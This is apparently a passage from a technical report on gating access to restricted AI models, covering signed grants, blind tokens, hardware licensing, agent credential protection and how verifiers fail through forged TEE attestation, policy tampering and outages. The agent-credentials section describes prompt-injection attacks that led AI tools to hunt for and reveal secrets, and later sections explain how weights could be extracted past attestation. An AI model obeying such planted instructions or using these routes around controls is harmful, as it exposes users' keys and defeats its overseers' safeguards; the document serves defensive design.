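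Requiring the signature helps most when the classifier doesn't run at all. In an ordinary serving stack, the model answers anyway, as happened for eleven months on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. A loader that required the signature would have stopped those platforms on the first day, and someone would have had to approve an exemption to restart them. A request without a signature could also go to a weaker model that needs no gate, much as Fable 5 already passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

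The classifier would need its own isolated environment, because an intruder who controlled it could sign anything. There would be much more to protect than with a verifier, since the classifier is itself an AI model and has to read every prompt. Its signature would also show only that it found no problem, so a successful jailbreak would still receive a valid signature.

A signature before inference covers only the prompt, but Anthropic currently runs classifiers over the model's answers too. To enforce the check on answers, the loader would have to hold back each part of an answer until the classifier had signed it. If the loader released 50 tokens at a time, a 500-token answer would need ten more signatures.

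### What the checks cost

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a second and each answer has 500 tokens. If the verifier approved every token, it would have to make

10,000 × 500 = 5,000,000 checks a second

Approving each request once takes 10,000 checks a second. If each client sends one request every ten seconds, the service has 100,000 active clients. With five-minute grants, the verifier has to issue

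100,000 / 300 ≈ 333 grants a second

| What the verifier approves | Operations per second | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 5,000,000 | Nothing: the provider can cut off an answer at any word |
| Every request | 10,000 | An answer that has begun runs to its end |
| Five minutes of use | about 333 | The verifier no longer approves each prompt, and cancelled access can last five more minutes |

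Approving every token is rarely worthwhile. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, so checking every token instead of once per answer would take 500 times the work and end access at most ten seconds sooner. If each check took a millisecond and the model had to wait for it, the checks would also add half a second to the answer. Checking during an answer makes more sense for long-running agents, and a check every 100 tokens would take only 50,000 operations a second.

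Five-minute grants reduce the verifier's work by a further factor of 30, because each grant covers about 30 requests. Such a grant isn't tied to one prompt, so the customer also has to sign each request. The loaders can share the work of checking those 10,000 signatures a second. With 1,000 loaders, each would check about ten a second.

A provider using the faster commercial module from the Parfait comparison would need about 25 devices to sign five-minute grants, 730 to sign every request and 365,000 to sign every token. HSMs built for data centres can sign thousands of messages a second, so a provider could afford either of the first two options.

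### Proving permission without giving a name

Grants that name the customer let the provider connect every prompt to a person. Anthropic separates prompts from customers' identities partly by contract. According to Anthropic, the company Persona collects and holds customers' identity documents and selfies, but Anthropic can view them when it needs to, such as when reviewing an appeal.

Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s, give a stronger separation. The verifier checks who the customer is and then signs a token without seeing it. With the RSA signature method, the verifier has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a private number *d*, and a customer gets a token like this:

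1. The customer logs in, and the verifier checks that she is entitled to use the model.
2. Her device picks a random token and computes its hash *m*. It also picks a random number *r* and sends the verifier *b* = *m* × *r*^*e* (mod *N*).
3. The verifier returns *b*^*d*, which equals *m*^*d* × *r* (mod *N*).
4. The device divides by *r*, which leaves *s* = *m*^*d* (mod *N*), an ordinary signature on *m*.
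5. Later, without logging in, the device sends the token and *s* with a prompt. The server checks that *s*^*e* = *m* (mod *N*) and that nobody has used the token before.

A small example uses *N* = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27, though real keys are hundreds of digits long. If *m* = 7 and *r* = 3, the device sends 7 × 3³ = 24 (mod 55). The verifier returns 29, and dividing by 3 (mod 55) gives *s* = 28. The server accepts this because 28³ = 7 (mod 55). The verifier receives only 24, which any other usable token could also have produced with a different *r*, so the verifier and the server can't match the token to the login even if they compare their records.

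The Privacy Pass standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024, turn this into a general protocol for websites. They separate the party that checks the customer, the party that signs the tokens and the service that accepts them. Anyone with the public key can check the signature on one kind of token, while checking another kind requires the secret key. The first kind suits a loader better because an intruder who broke into the loader still couldn't make tokens.

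Apple uses blind signatures in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The device first shows Apple that it is entitled to the service and receives a blind-signed token. It exchanges that token for a batch of single-use tokens and uses one for each request. A relay run by another company hides the device's IP address, which would otherwise identify many users despite the blind signature. Apple can tell that an entitled device sent the request, but not which one.

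A provider could use a separate signing key for each tier, so that a token shows the server only the customer's tier. If the provider also changes the keys every day, old tokens expire without carrying a date, and the server has to store spent tokens only until the next change. At 10,000 requests a second and 32 bytes per token, a day's spent tokens take up about 28 gigabytes.

Small tiers offer little anonymity, because a token from a tier with 25 users can only have come from one of those 25. A dishonest verifier could give each customer a different key and later use it to recognize that customer's tokens. Customers' devices need a way, such as a public log, to confirm that everyone receives the same key.

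Anonymity also makes it hard to ban anyone. If a classifier flags a request, the provider can refuse it but doesn't know which account to close, and the sender can try again with the next token. The verifier can limit these retries by issuing each customer, say, 100 tokens a day. Another option is to give each customer 20 tokens and sign a replacement after every request that the classifier doesn't flag. An abuser would then run out after 20 flagged requests without anyone learning his name. Honest customers would eventually run out too. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of their requests, 20 tokens last about 2,000 requests on average, and a customer who wants to appeal has to reveal who she is.

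Providers have chosen monitoring over anonymity for restricted tiers. Anthropic generally requires everyone in its cyber programme to let it retain their data, though it exempts some organizations. It introduced 30-day retention for models of this class partly to detect attacks that spread over many requests. Blind tokens would prevent a provider from linking those requests. They are better suited to ordinary access, where the provider relies on the classifiers and already knows less about each customer.

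### Counting inferences in hardware

A provider has less control when the model runs on a device that somebody else owns. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, built a system that limits how often such a device can run a model. It is for small edge devices, such as cameras and medical sensors, whose processors have a protected area called the Secure World:

1. The model's provider signs an authorization with the user's public key, an identifier for the model and its program, and the maximum number of inferences.
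2. Code in the Secure World checks the provider's signature and stores the user's key and the limit.
3. For each inference, the user signs a request that includes the next number in the count.
4. The Secure World refuses if the user has reached the limit, if the number isn't new or if the signature is wrong.
5. Otherwise it blocks all other software, lets the model run, hides the model again and updates the count.

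The code that runs the model stays outside the Secure World, so a bug in it can't expose the device's other secrets. This reduced the trusted software from 34,865 lines to 1,523. In 100 runs on a development board, inference averaged 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) longer than the same task without isolation.

That figure doesn't show the full overhead of authorization, because the version used for comparison also authenticates requests. Installing a new authorization, which includes a signature check, took 457 milliseconds. A signed proof that the device had run the right model added 230 milliseconds to an inference.

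Kiri and colleagues also tried five attacks once each: reading the hidden part of the model, overwriting protected code, repeating an old request, exceeding the limit and using a false identifier. The device blocked them all. The researchers didn't consider attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb the chip to cause errors, although the owner of a device could do both.

The published algorithm appears to have two weaknesses. The authorization contains no date or serial number, so if the provider later lowers the limit, a user who kept the old authorization could present it again. The device also updates the count only after the model has run, whereas WhatsApp's backup system deducts an attempt before it responds. A user who cut the power just before the update would get an uncounted inference, though not necessarily its result. Kiri and colleagues propose that the device erase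 leftover data when it restarts, which would keep the user from recovering the result from that data.

The model in these tests was 76 kilobytes, about ten million times smaller than the 810-gigabyte model in vLLM's example, but a similar count in a cloud loader could still be useful against distillation. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as rud.is summarizes it, counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the copy. A client that sends one request every ten seconds would collect 10,000 in about 28 hours. With a limit of 1,000 requests a month per account, an attacker would need ten accounts to collect that many in a month, and each account would have to pass the identity check.

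### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers want to put the check into the AI chip, so that the chip stops working without a current licence. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. A block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence that contains it. The block checks the signature and allows a limited amount of use. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence, and because the block measures use instead of time, it doesn't need a trustworthy clock. With so many independent blocks, an attacker who opens the chip and disables a few of them gains little.

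Issuing the licences would take little computation. For a million chips with licences renewed every 30 days, the authority would issue about 23 licences a minute. If each chip had 1,000 blocks that needed separate signatures, the authority would have to produce about 390 signatures a second.

A chip licence controls whether a machine may compute at all. It can't distinguish a Fable 5 customer from a Mythos 5 customer, or a harmless prompt from a dangerous one, so it would complement a verifier rather than replace it. However, it could work after a theft, because someone who has copied the weights can bypass every gateway and loader but still needs chips to run them.

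The idea is still a proposal, and it would not affect chips already in use, which a thief could buy or rent. It would also give whoever held the licensing key the power to shut down other people's data centres, and a thief who copied the key could license every chip. Threshold signatures, which require several organizations to cooperate, would reduce both risks.

### Credentials for agents

Customers increasingly connect through AI agents, and a credential within an agent's reach is easy to steal. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the programming tool Nx took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The attackers' code prompted AI tools on those machines to search for secrets. Attackers can also hide instructions in the text an agent reads, telling it to reveal its keys.

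The simplest protection is to keep the key outside the agent's environment. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway* describes a product, OpenShell, that does this. The agent sends its request to a local address. A router removes any credential the agent supplied, adds the real API key and forwards the request to the model. If an operator changes the key, all running agents use the new one within about five seconds. These are NVIDIA's own claims. Anthropic similarly advises outside organizations that test its models for cyber capabilities to keep API keys outside the test environment, which should normally connect only to the model's API.

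A compromised agent then can't steal the key, but it can still send any prompt through the router. The router therefore needs its own spending limit and should offer the agent only the tier that its task requires. The router also holds the key in readable form, so an attacker who breaks into it can steal the key, as attackers tried to do with LiteLLM gateways.

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's proposed Agent Authenticator replaces the copyable key with a private key in security hardware. A person uses a passkey to sign a "mandate", which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when its permission ends. A separate program controls the private key and signs only requests that fit the mandate. Before signing a request for a risky action, the program sends a description to the person's phone and asks for approval of that action alone. The service then issues a short-lived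 token that works only with the agent's key. In an AI service, a mandate could let an agent use an ordinary model freely but require a person to approve each use of a restricted one.

The program also logs every request it signs or refuses. Each signature includes a fingerprint of the log up to that point, so the services the agent contacts can later show whether someone has altered the log.

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, the inventor, compared the design with five real incidents and judged, without testing it, that it would have blocked three and limited the damage in the other two. Malware on the same computer could request a signature from the program. The program is supposed to reject requests from software it didn't launch, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which process sent a request, and an intruder with administrator rights could defeat the check. An agent that follows a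 hidden instruction can still misuse any service its mandate allows. Phone approvals are the main defence against this, but people who receive many approval requests may stop reading them.

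## How can the verifier itself fail?

An isolated verifier can make the wrong decision even if nobody breaches its isolation. The hardware evidence may be false, or the code that checks it may have a flaw. An administrator can also approve the wrong software, machine or person. If the verifier stops working, the operator has to choose between turning customers away and admitting them unchecked.

### Forged hardware evidence

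A key service assumes that only a genuine protected machine can sign an attestation report. In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks that defeat this assumption for someone who can open the server.

WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targets SGX, the older of Intel's two TEEs. It extracted the attestation key from an Intel server that was "in fully trusted status", the researchers told The Hacker News (2025), so a key service would have had no reason to reject the server's reports. According to SecurityWeek, the equipment can be built from second-hand electronics for under $1,000. Battering RAM, developed by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, works on both Intel and AMD servers with hardware that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It needs only limited access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff could have,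 and leaves no trace.

Both attacks work only on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to the newer DDR5, using equipment that again cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but an intruder who runs the host already does.

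Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that reported its status as `UpToDate`, the status that Li and colleagues' strict key-release policy required. With the key, Chuang's team could sign a report for any software, including software that ran without protection. They also ran a language-model application outside any TEE and passed NVIDIA's attestation by using evidence from a GPU in a different computer.

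Researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. A verifier that signs grants inside a TEE has a similar key in memory, which is a good reason to keep it in an HSM instead.

Intel and AMD both consider these physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates this position and lists three affected generations of Xeon processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to members of the Battering RAM team. For newer Xeon processors, Intel recommends a memory-integrity mode that gives additional protection against Battering RAM.

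A chip maker can choose to protect against an attack it considers out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a different physical attack on its security processor (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). Memory encryption is harder to change because it is built into the chip. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update couldn't fix the encryption, and they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

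Two attacks from 2026 need no physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read the memory of protected virtual machines on AMD processors and forge their attestation reports. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with AMD's current TEE. Anyone with that secret can forge a report that claims any firmware version, so a key service can't prevent the forgery by requiring the latest version.

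| Attack | Processors | Access needed | Equipment | What it exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | Physical | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon; AMD servers | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Protected memory; on Intel, also attestation keys | Out of scope; Intel suggests integrity mode on newer chips |
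| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Physical, plus control of the kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside AMD virtual machines | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigations |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD servers | Control of the host's firmware | None | Protected memory; forged reports | Firmware updates for flaws of this kind, according to Shen and Qin |
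| Shen and Qin's attack (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Full control of the host's software and firmware | None | Root secret; forged reports for any version | A notice on the first stage; no action on the second |

AMD replied to Shen and Qin that the second stage depends on the first, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That is true, but it doesn't help a model's owner, because the disclosed flaw is in start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture. An owner's safest response is to leave that generation of processors off the approved list.

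### The developer's own data centre

Locks and guards make a developer's own servers hard to attack physically, but they don't protect its key service from forged reports. An attacker can buy a server of an approved type, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to sign a false report that the server is running the developer's approved software. If he also controls the serving stack, he can copy the encrypted weights and send the report to the key service. If the service accepts reports from any genuine processor, it would then send him the decryption key.

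The key service therefore has to know which processors belong to the developer. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a way to prove this, using the unique number that each of the main server TEEs provides for its processor:

1. The organization that runs a server reads the processor's number from evidence the manufacturer has signed.
2. It signs a certificate that contains the number.
3. The key service checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the processor's number in the manufacturer's evidence with the one in the certificate. It refuses if they differ.

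A key extracted from the attacker's own server fails at step 3 because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to his processor. The certificate contains the processor's number instead of its attestation key because the key changes with every firmware update.

In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took 5.2 milliseconds on one Intel TEE and 5.5 on the other. Checks of AMD and Arm evidence took less than 10 milliseconds, though the Arm evidence came from an emulator because no production hardware was available. Sakurai, who works for the Japanese company Acompany, argues that the check would stop forged reports but tested only its speed.

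Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, defines a signed statement that a machine belongs to a named owner. *Mind the Gap* describes a third scheme, which adds evidence from the data-centre operator to the chip maker's. According to Sakurai, that scheme depends on a separate security chip or a software version of one, which takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond. A developer with a single group of servers may need none of these schemes, because it can list its processors' ID numbers in the key service's policy.

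Such a list also stops an attacker from quietly redirecting a connection from an approved machine to an identical one in his own building. The two machines have the same software measurements, but their processors have different numbers.

A certificate shows who registered a server, not where the server is now. A stolen server, or one sent away for repair, keeps a valid certificate until the owner cancels it. Sakurai's tool makes the check for cancelled certificates optional, but a key service that guards weights should always run it. The owner should also cancel a server's certificate before the server leaves the building.

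Sakurai's design does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines. To guard against a dishonest technician, the developer has to rely on ordinary precautions, such as requiring two people for any maintenance and inspecting new hardware on arrival. The Hacker News notes that an attacker could also install the WireTap device in the supply chain, before the server reaches its owner.

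Inside a guarded building, remote attacks are a greater danger than physical ones. An intruder who remotely takes over a host's firmware is using a processor on the developer's list, so checking the list would not catch him. Only better hardware, or updates that the key service can reliably verify, would stop him from forging the processor's reports.

### The customer's site

The approved list doesn't stop a customer who runs the model in its own building from stealing the weights, because the customer's server is already on the list. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestation gives no details about a machine's surroundings, so whoever relies on it has to trust the physical location. Because the customer controls that location, protecting the weights depends on trusting the customer.

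Attestation still keeps out an administrator who only has a login, but it is weak protection against an organization that can keep a server for months and spend $1,000 on equipment to steal a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The developer could install the servers itself in a sealed, monitored cage that only its own staff may open. This would turn part of the customer's building into a small guarded data centre, with similar costs.

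A developer should keep the weights of its most dangerous models out of customers' buildings until processors resist these attacks. A contract and occasional inspections may be enough for a less sensitive model, especially if newer models will soon replace it.

### Flaws in the code that checks evidence

Even genuine hardware evidence can be dangerous to a verifier, because the verifier has to read the evidence before it can check whether to trust it. Attestation reports and certificates are complicated binary files whose formats differ between manufacturers, and an attacker can send a malformed one to exploit a bug in the code that reads it. A key service for AI weights typically has to read at least two formats, one for the processor and one for the GPU.

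*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trustee, an open-source attestation service, has 11 checkers for different platforms. All of them run inside the main program with its full privileges. A bug in the checker for a rarely used platform could therefore let an attacker approve machines of every other type.

TrustMee moves each checker into a sandbox, an enclosed area where a program can use only the functions that its host allows. It uses WebAssembly, a program format that web browsers use to run code from strangers. A check proceeds as follows:

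1. A server sends its attestation evidence and identifies the checker that can read it, or includes the checker itself.
2. The host program computes the checker's hash and looks for a signature on it.
3. The checker runs in the sandbox with a limit on how much computation it may do. Without a trusted signature, it gets a stricter limit and no network access.
4. The host compares the checker's results, hash and signer with the owner's policy, then signs the verdict.

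The server supplies the code used to verify it, so an attacker could send a checker that approves everything. The policy would reject the result because that checker's hash wouldn't be on the owner's list. The host also has to choose the policy without relying on what the checker reports. Otherwise, a malicious checker for one platform could claim to have examined another.

The sandbox limits the damage from a bug but doesn't make the checker correct. If an approved checker for AMD processors accepts false AMD evidence, the verifier will too. The faulty checker still can't read the key that signs verdicts or interfere with the checks on Intel machines.

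Sadri Sinaki and colleagues used one unmodified host to handle evidence from three hardware TEEs and two kinds of software, running each speed test 50 times. Sandboxed checks of AMD evidence took 3.67 times as long as ordinary Trustee's. When the host did the cryptography, they took 1.47 times as long, adding less than 3 milliseconds. Checks for the two Intel TEEs were 3.3% and 6.7% faster than ordinary Trustee's, but only because the team had switched to a faster library. Ordinary code using the same library was roughly three times as fast as the sandboxed version. The first use of a new checker can add a quarter to half a second.

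These delays hardly matter when a server loads weights, since loading is rare and takes much longer than the delays. The security result is less certain, because the team argued that the sandbox would contain an attack but didn't try to break out of it. Their argument assumes that code can't escape the sandbox, but the compiler they used has had two known bugs, from 2021 and 2023, that could have allowed an escape.

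A developer that buys all its servers from one manufacturer can defend itself more simply by removing every checker it doesn't need. Sandboxing is more useful to a cloud company or a public attestation service that must accept many kinds of machine. Neither approach helps against TEE.fail, because a report signed with a stolen key is still well formed.

### People who can change the rules

An administrator who can edit the verifier's policy can add his own program to the list of approved software or his own name to the list of vetted customers, so he doesn't need to forge evidence.

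Confidential computing doesn't protect against such an administrator. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, it also doesn't protect against a malicious disk image from the model's provider or an application that records its users' data. In both cases, attestation would correctly identify the approved software, but that software would be harmful. For sensitive deployments, NVIDIA suggests source-code reviews, outside audits or evidence from reproducible builds.

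As with key releases, the remedy is to require several people's approval for each change. The verifier has to enforce this itself, because an administrator could bypass an approval step that exists only in a ticketing system. In a simple version, the verifier stores the public keys of three approvers and accepts a new policy *P* with version number *v* only if

two approvers other than the proposer have signed (*P*, *v*) ∧ *v* > current version

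The version number prevents an attacker from resubmitting an old policy that still has valid signatures but approves software with a known flaw. The list of approvers needs at least the same protection as the policy, or an administrator could replace all three.

Approvers also need to understand what they are signing. A person who sees only a hash has to take the proposer's word for what it represents. If the build is reproducible, each approver's computer can check the hash against the reviewed source code before the approver signs.

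The rules can be looser for removing access than for adding it. If one person on duty can act alone to revoke access for a customer or a software version, the operator can respond quickly to an attack. A dishonest employee could misuse this power to interrupt the service, but not to let anyone in.

Separate approval fails if the approvers conspire or sign without checking. A public log helps outsiders detect this. The verifier does not act on a policy change until it has proof that the change is in the log. SafetyPin's HSMs apply the same rule to recovery attempts. Google's Project Oak uses such a log for signed statements about its programs. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that records where TEE machines are located, combines a log with separate approval. According to Sakurai, several organizations run the alliance's registry together, and each addition needs a majority vote.

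The verifier can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. If the log arranges the hashes of its *n* entries in a tree, a proof that one entry is present needs about log₂ *n* further hashes. For a log with a million entries, that is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

A log only reveals a bad change if somebody reads it. The model's owner could have an outside auditor compare each new software hash with the list of announced releases and flag any that doesn't match. The operator might show the auditor a different log from the one the verifier sees, so the auditor and verifier should regularly compare log digests. A waiting period of, say, 24 hours before a new policy takes effect would give the auditor time to object, though urgent security updates would need a faster route with more approvers.

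Software hashes can usually be public, but a list of customers with access to offensive cyber tools can't. The operator could publish a hash of each customer's entry combined with a secret random number and show the full entry only to the auditor. If the hashes didn't include the random numbers, anyone could test the names of likely customers against them.

### Enrolling the wrong person or machine

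During enrolment, the provider decides who someone is and records their credential. If an impostor gets through and registers his own public key, every later signature from him is valid. The verifier can show that the same key holder has returned, but not that the provider enrolled the right person.

In one public example of such a failure, OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks on individuals and withdrew Daybreak Blue access from the affected accounts. An isolated verifier would have kept accepting those accounts until OpenAI cancelled them.

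Even a fairly accurate identity check admits some impostors when many people apply. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for restricted access and 100 of them use false identities. If the check catches 95% of the impostors and wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants, it admits

100 × 0.05 = 5 impostors

and turns away 198 honest people. If the impostors may try three times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the expected number admitted rises to

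100 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 14

Limiting attempts helps here, as it does with PINs, but the limit is harder to enforce because an impostor can return under another name. A provider can compare photographs, payment details and devices across applications to find repeated attempts. It can also give new customers limited access at first and require a second, independent check before it lifts the most important safeguards.

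Machines need enrolment too. If an administrator registers an attacker's server by mistake, Sakurai's check will confirm that the server belongs to the organization. The person who registers a server should stand in front of it, or have a trusted colleague do so, because a report with a genuine processor's number can be sent from anywhere.

Nationality is particularly hard for an online service to verify. A passport shows one nationality, but its holder may have others, and many people prove their identity with a driving licence that doesn't show nationality. For a company account, the provider would need to know the nationality of every employee who can send a prompt, including those who use the model through an internal program with a shared key. A provider that suddenly had to exclude people by nationality might have to suspend the service for everyone until it could check them.

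The difficulty of checking users' nationalities could explain the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Proving that it was the cause would require the terms of the restriction that applied to Anthropic and evidence that the company could have kept the models running if it had known its users' nationalities.

### When the verifier is down

A verifier that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for

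365 × 24 × 0.001 = 8.76 hours a year

During those hours, the enforcer can refuse every request, admit every request, or keep accepting grants the verifier has already issued. Refusing every request is the safest choice but leaves customers without service for the full 8.76 hours. Admitting every request avoids the interruption but lets an attacker who can crash the verifier or block its network connection control when requests go unchecked and for how long.

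Causing an outage may be easy. TrustMee limits the computation for each check, but Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still overload the service with requests unless something else limits how many it receives. In NVIDIA's model, the machine's operator can also switch it off or block its network.

Grants that are still valid soften an outage without admitting anyone new. Suppose that customers use the service continuously and renew their grants only when they expire. If an outage lasts *D* and grants last *L*, the average customer loses

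*D* − *L*/2 if *D* is longer than *L*

*D*² / 2*L* if *D* is no longer than *L*

If the 8.76 hours consist of separate 30-minute outages, the choices compare as follows:

| Rule during an outage | Average loss of service per year | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 8.8 hours | None from unchecked access |
| Accept existing five-minute grants | 8.0 hours | Cancelled access can last 5 more minutes |
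| Accept existing one-hour grants | 2.2 hours | Cancelled access can last another hour |
| Accept existing one-day grants | 5.5 minutes | Cancelled access can last another day |
| Admit everyone | None | Anyone can use the model while the verifier is down |

Five-minute grants hardly help with outages of this length, but early renewal helps more. If customers renew one-hour grants every 30 minutes, they always have at least 30 minutes left when an outage begins, so a 30-minute outage interrupts nobody. This doubles the number of grants the verifier has to sign. A grant tied to a single request gives no reserve, because the customer needs a new one for the next request.

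A provider could use different rules for different customers. It could issue one-hour grants for the ordinary model, whose safety classifiers still run during an outage, and keep five-minute grants for restricted capabilities. Vetted security teams would then lose access first, which could be serious if they are responding to an attack. The provider could give such teams a separate verifier or an agreed emergency procedure that requires two people's approval.

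Spare verifiers make a complete outage less likely. If two verifiers are each down 0.1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. But the same faulty update or expired certificate can disable both. The operator should update them at different times and, if possible, run them in different data centres. Each additional verifier also gives an attacker another place to obtain a false grant.

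If the enforcer accepts expired grants for an extra hour whenever it can't reach the verifier, the provider has to count that hour as part of every grant's lifetime. The enforcer can't distinguish a broken verifier from one whose messages an attacker is blocking, so an intruder in the serving stack could block the messages and keep using copied grants for the extra hour.
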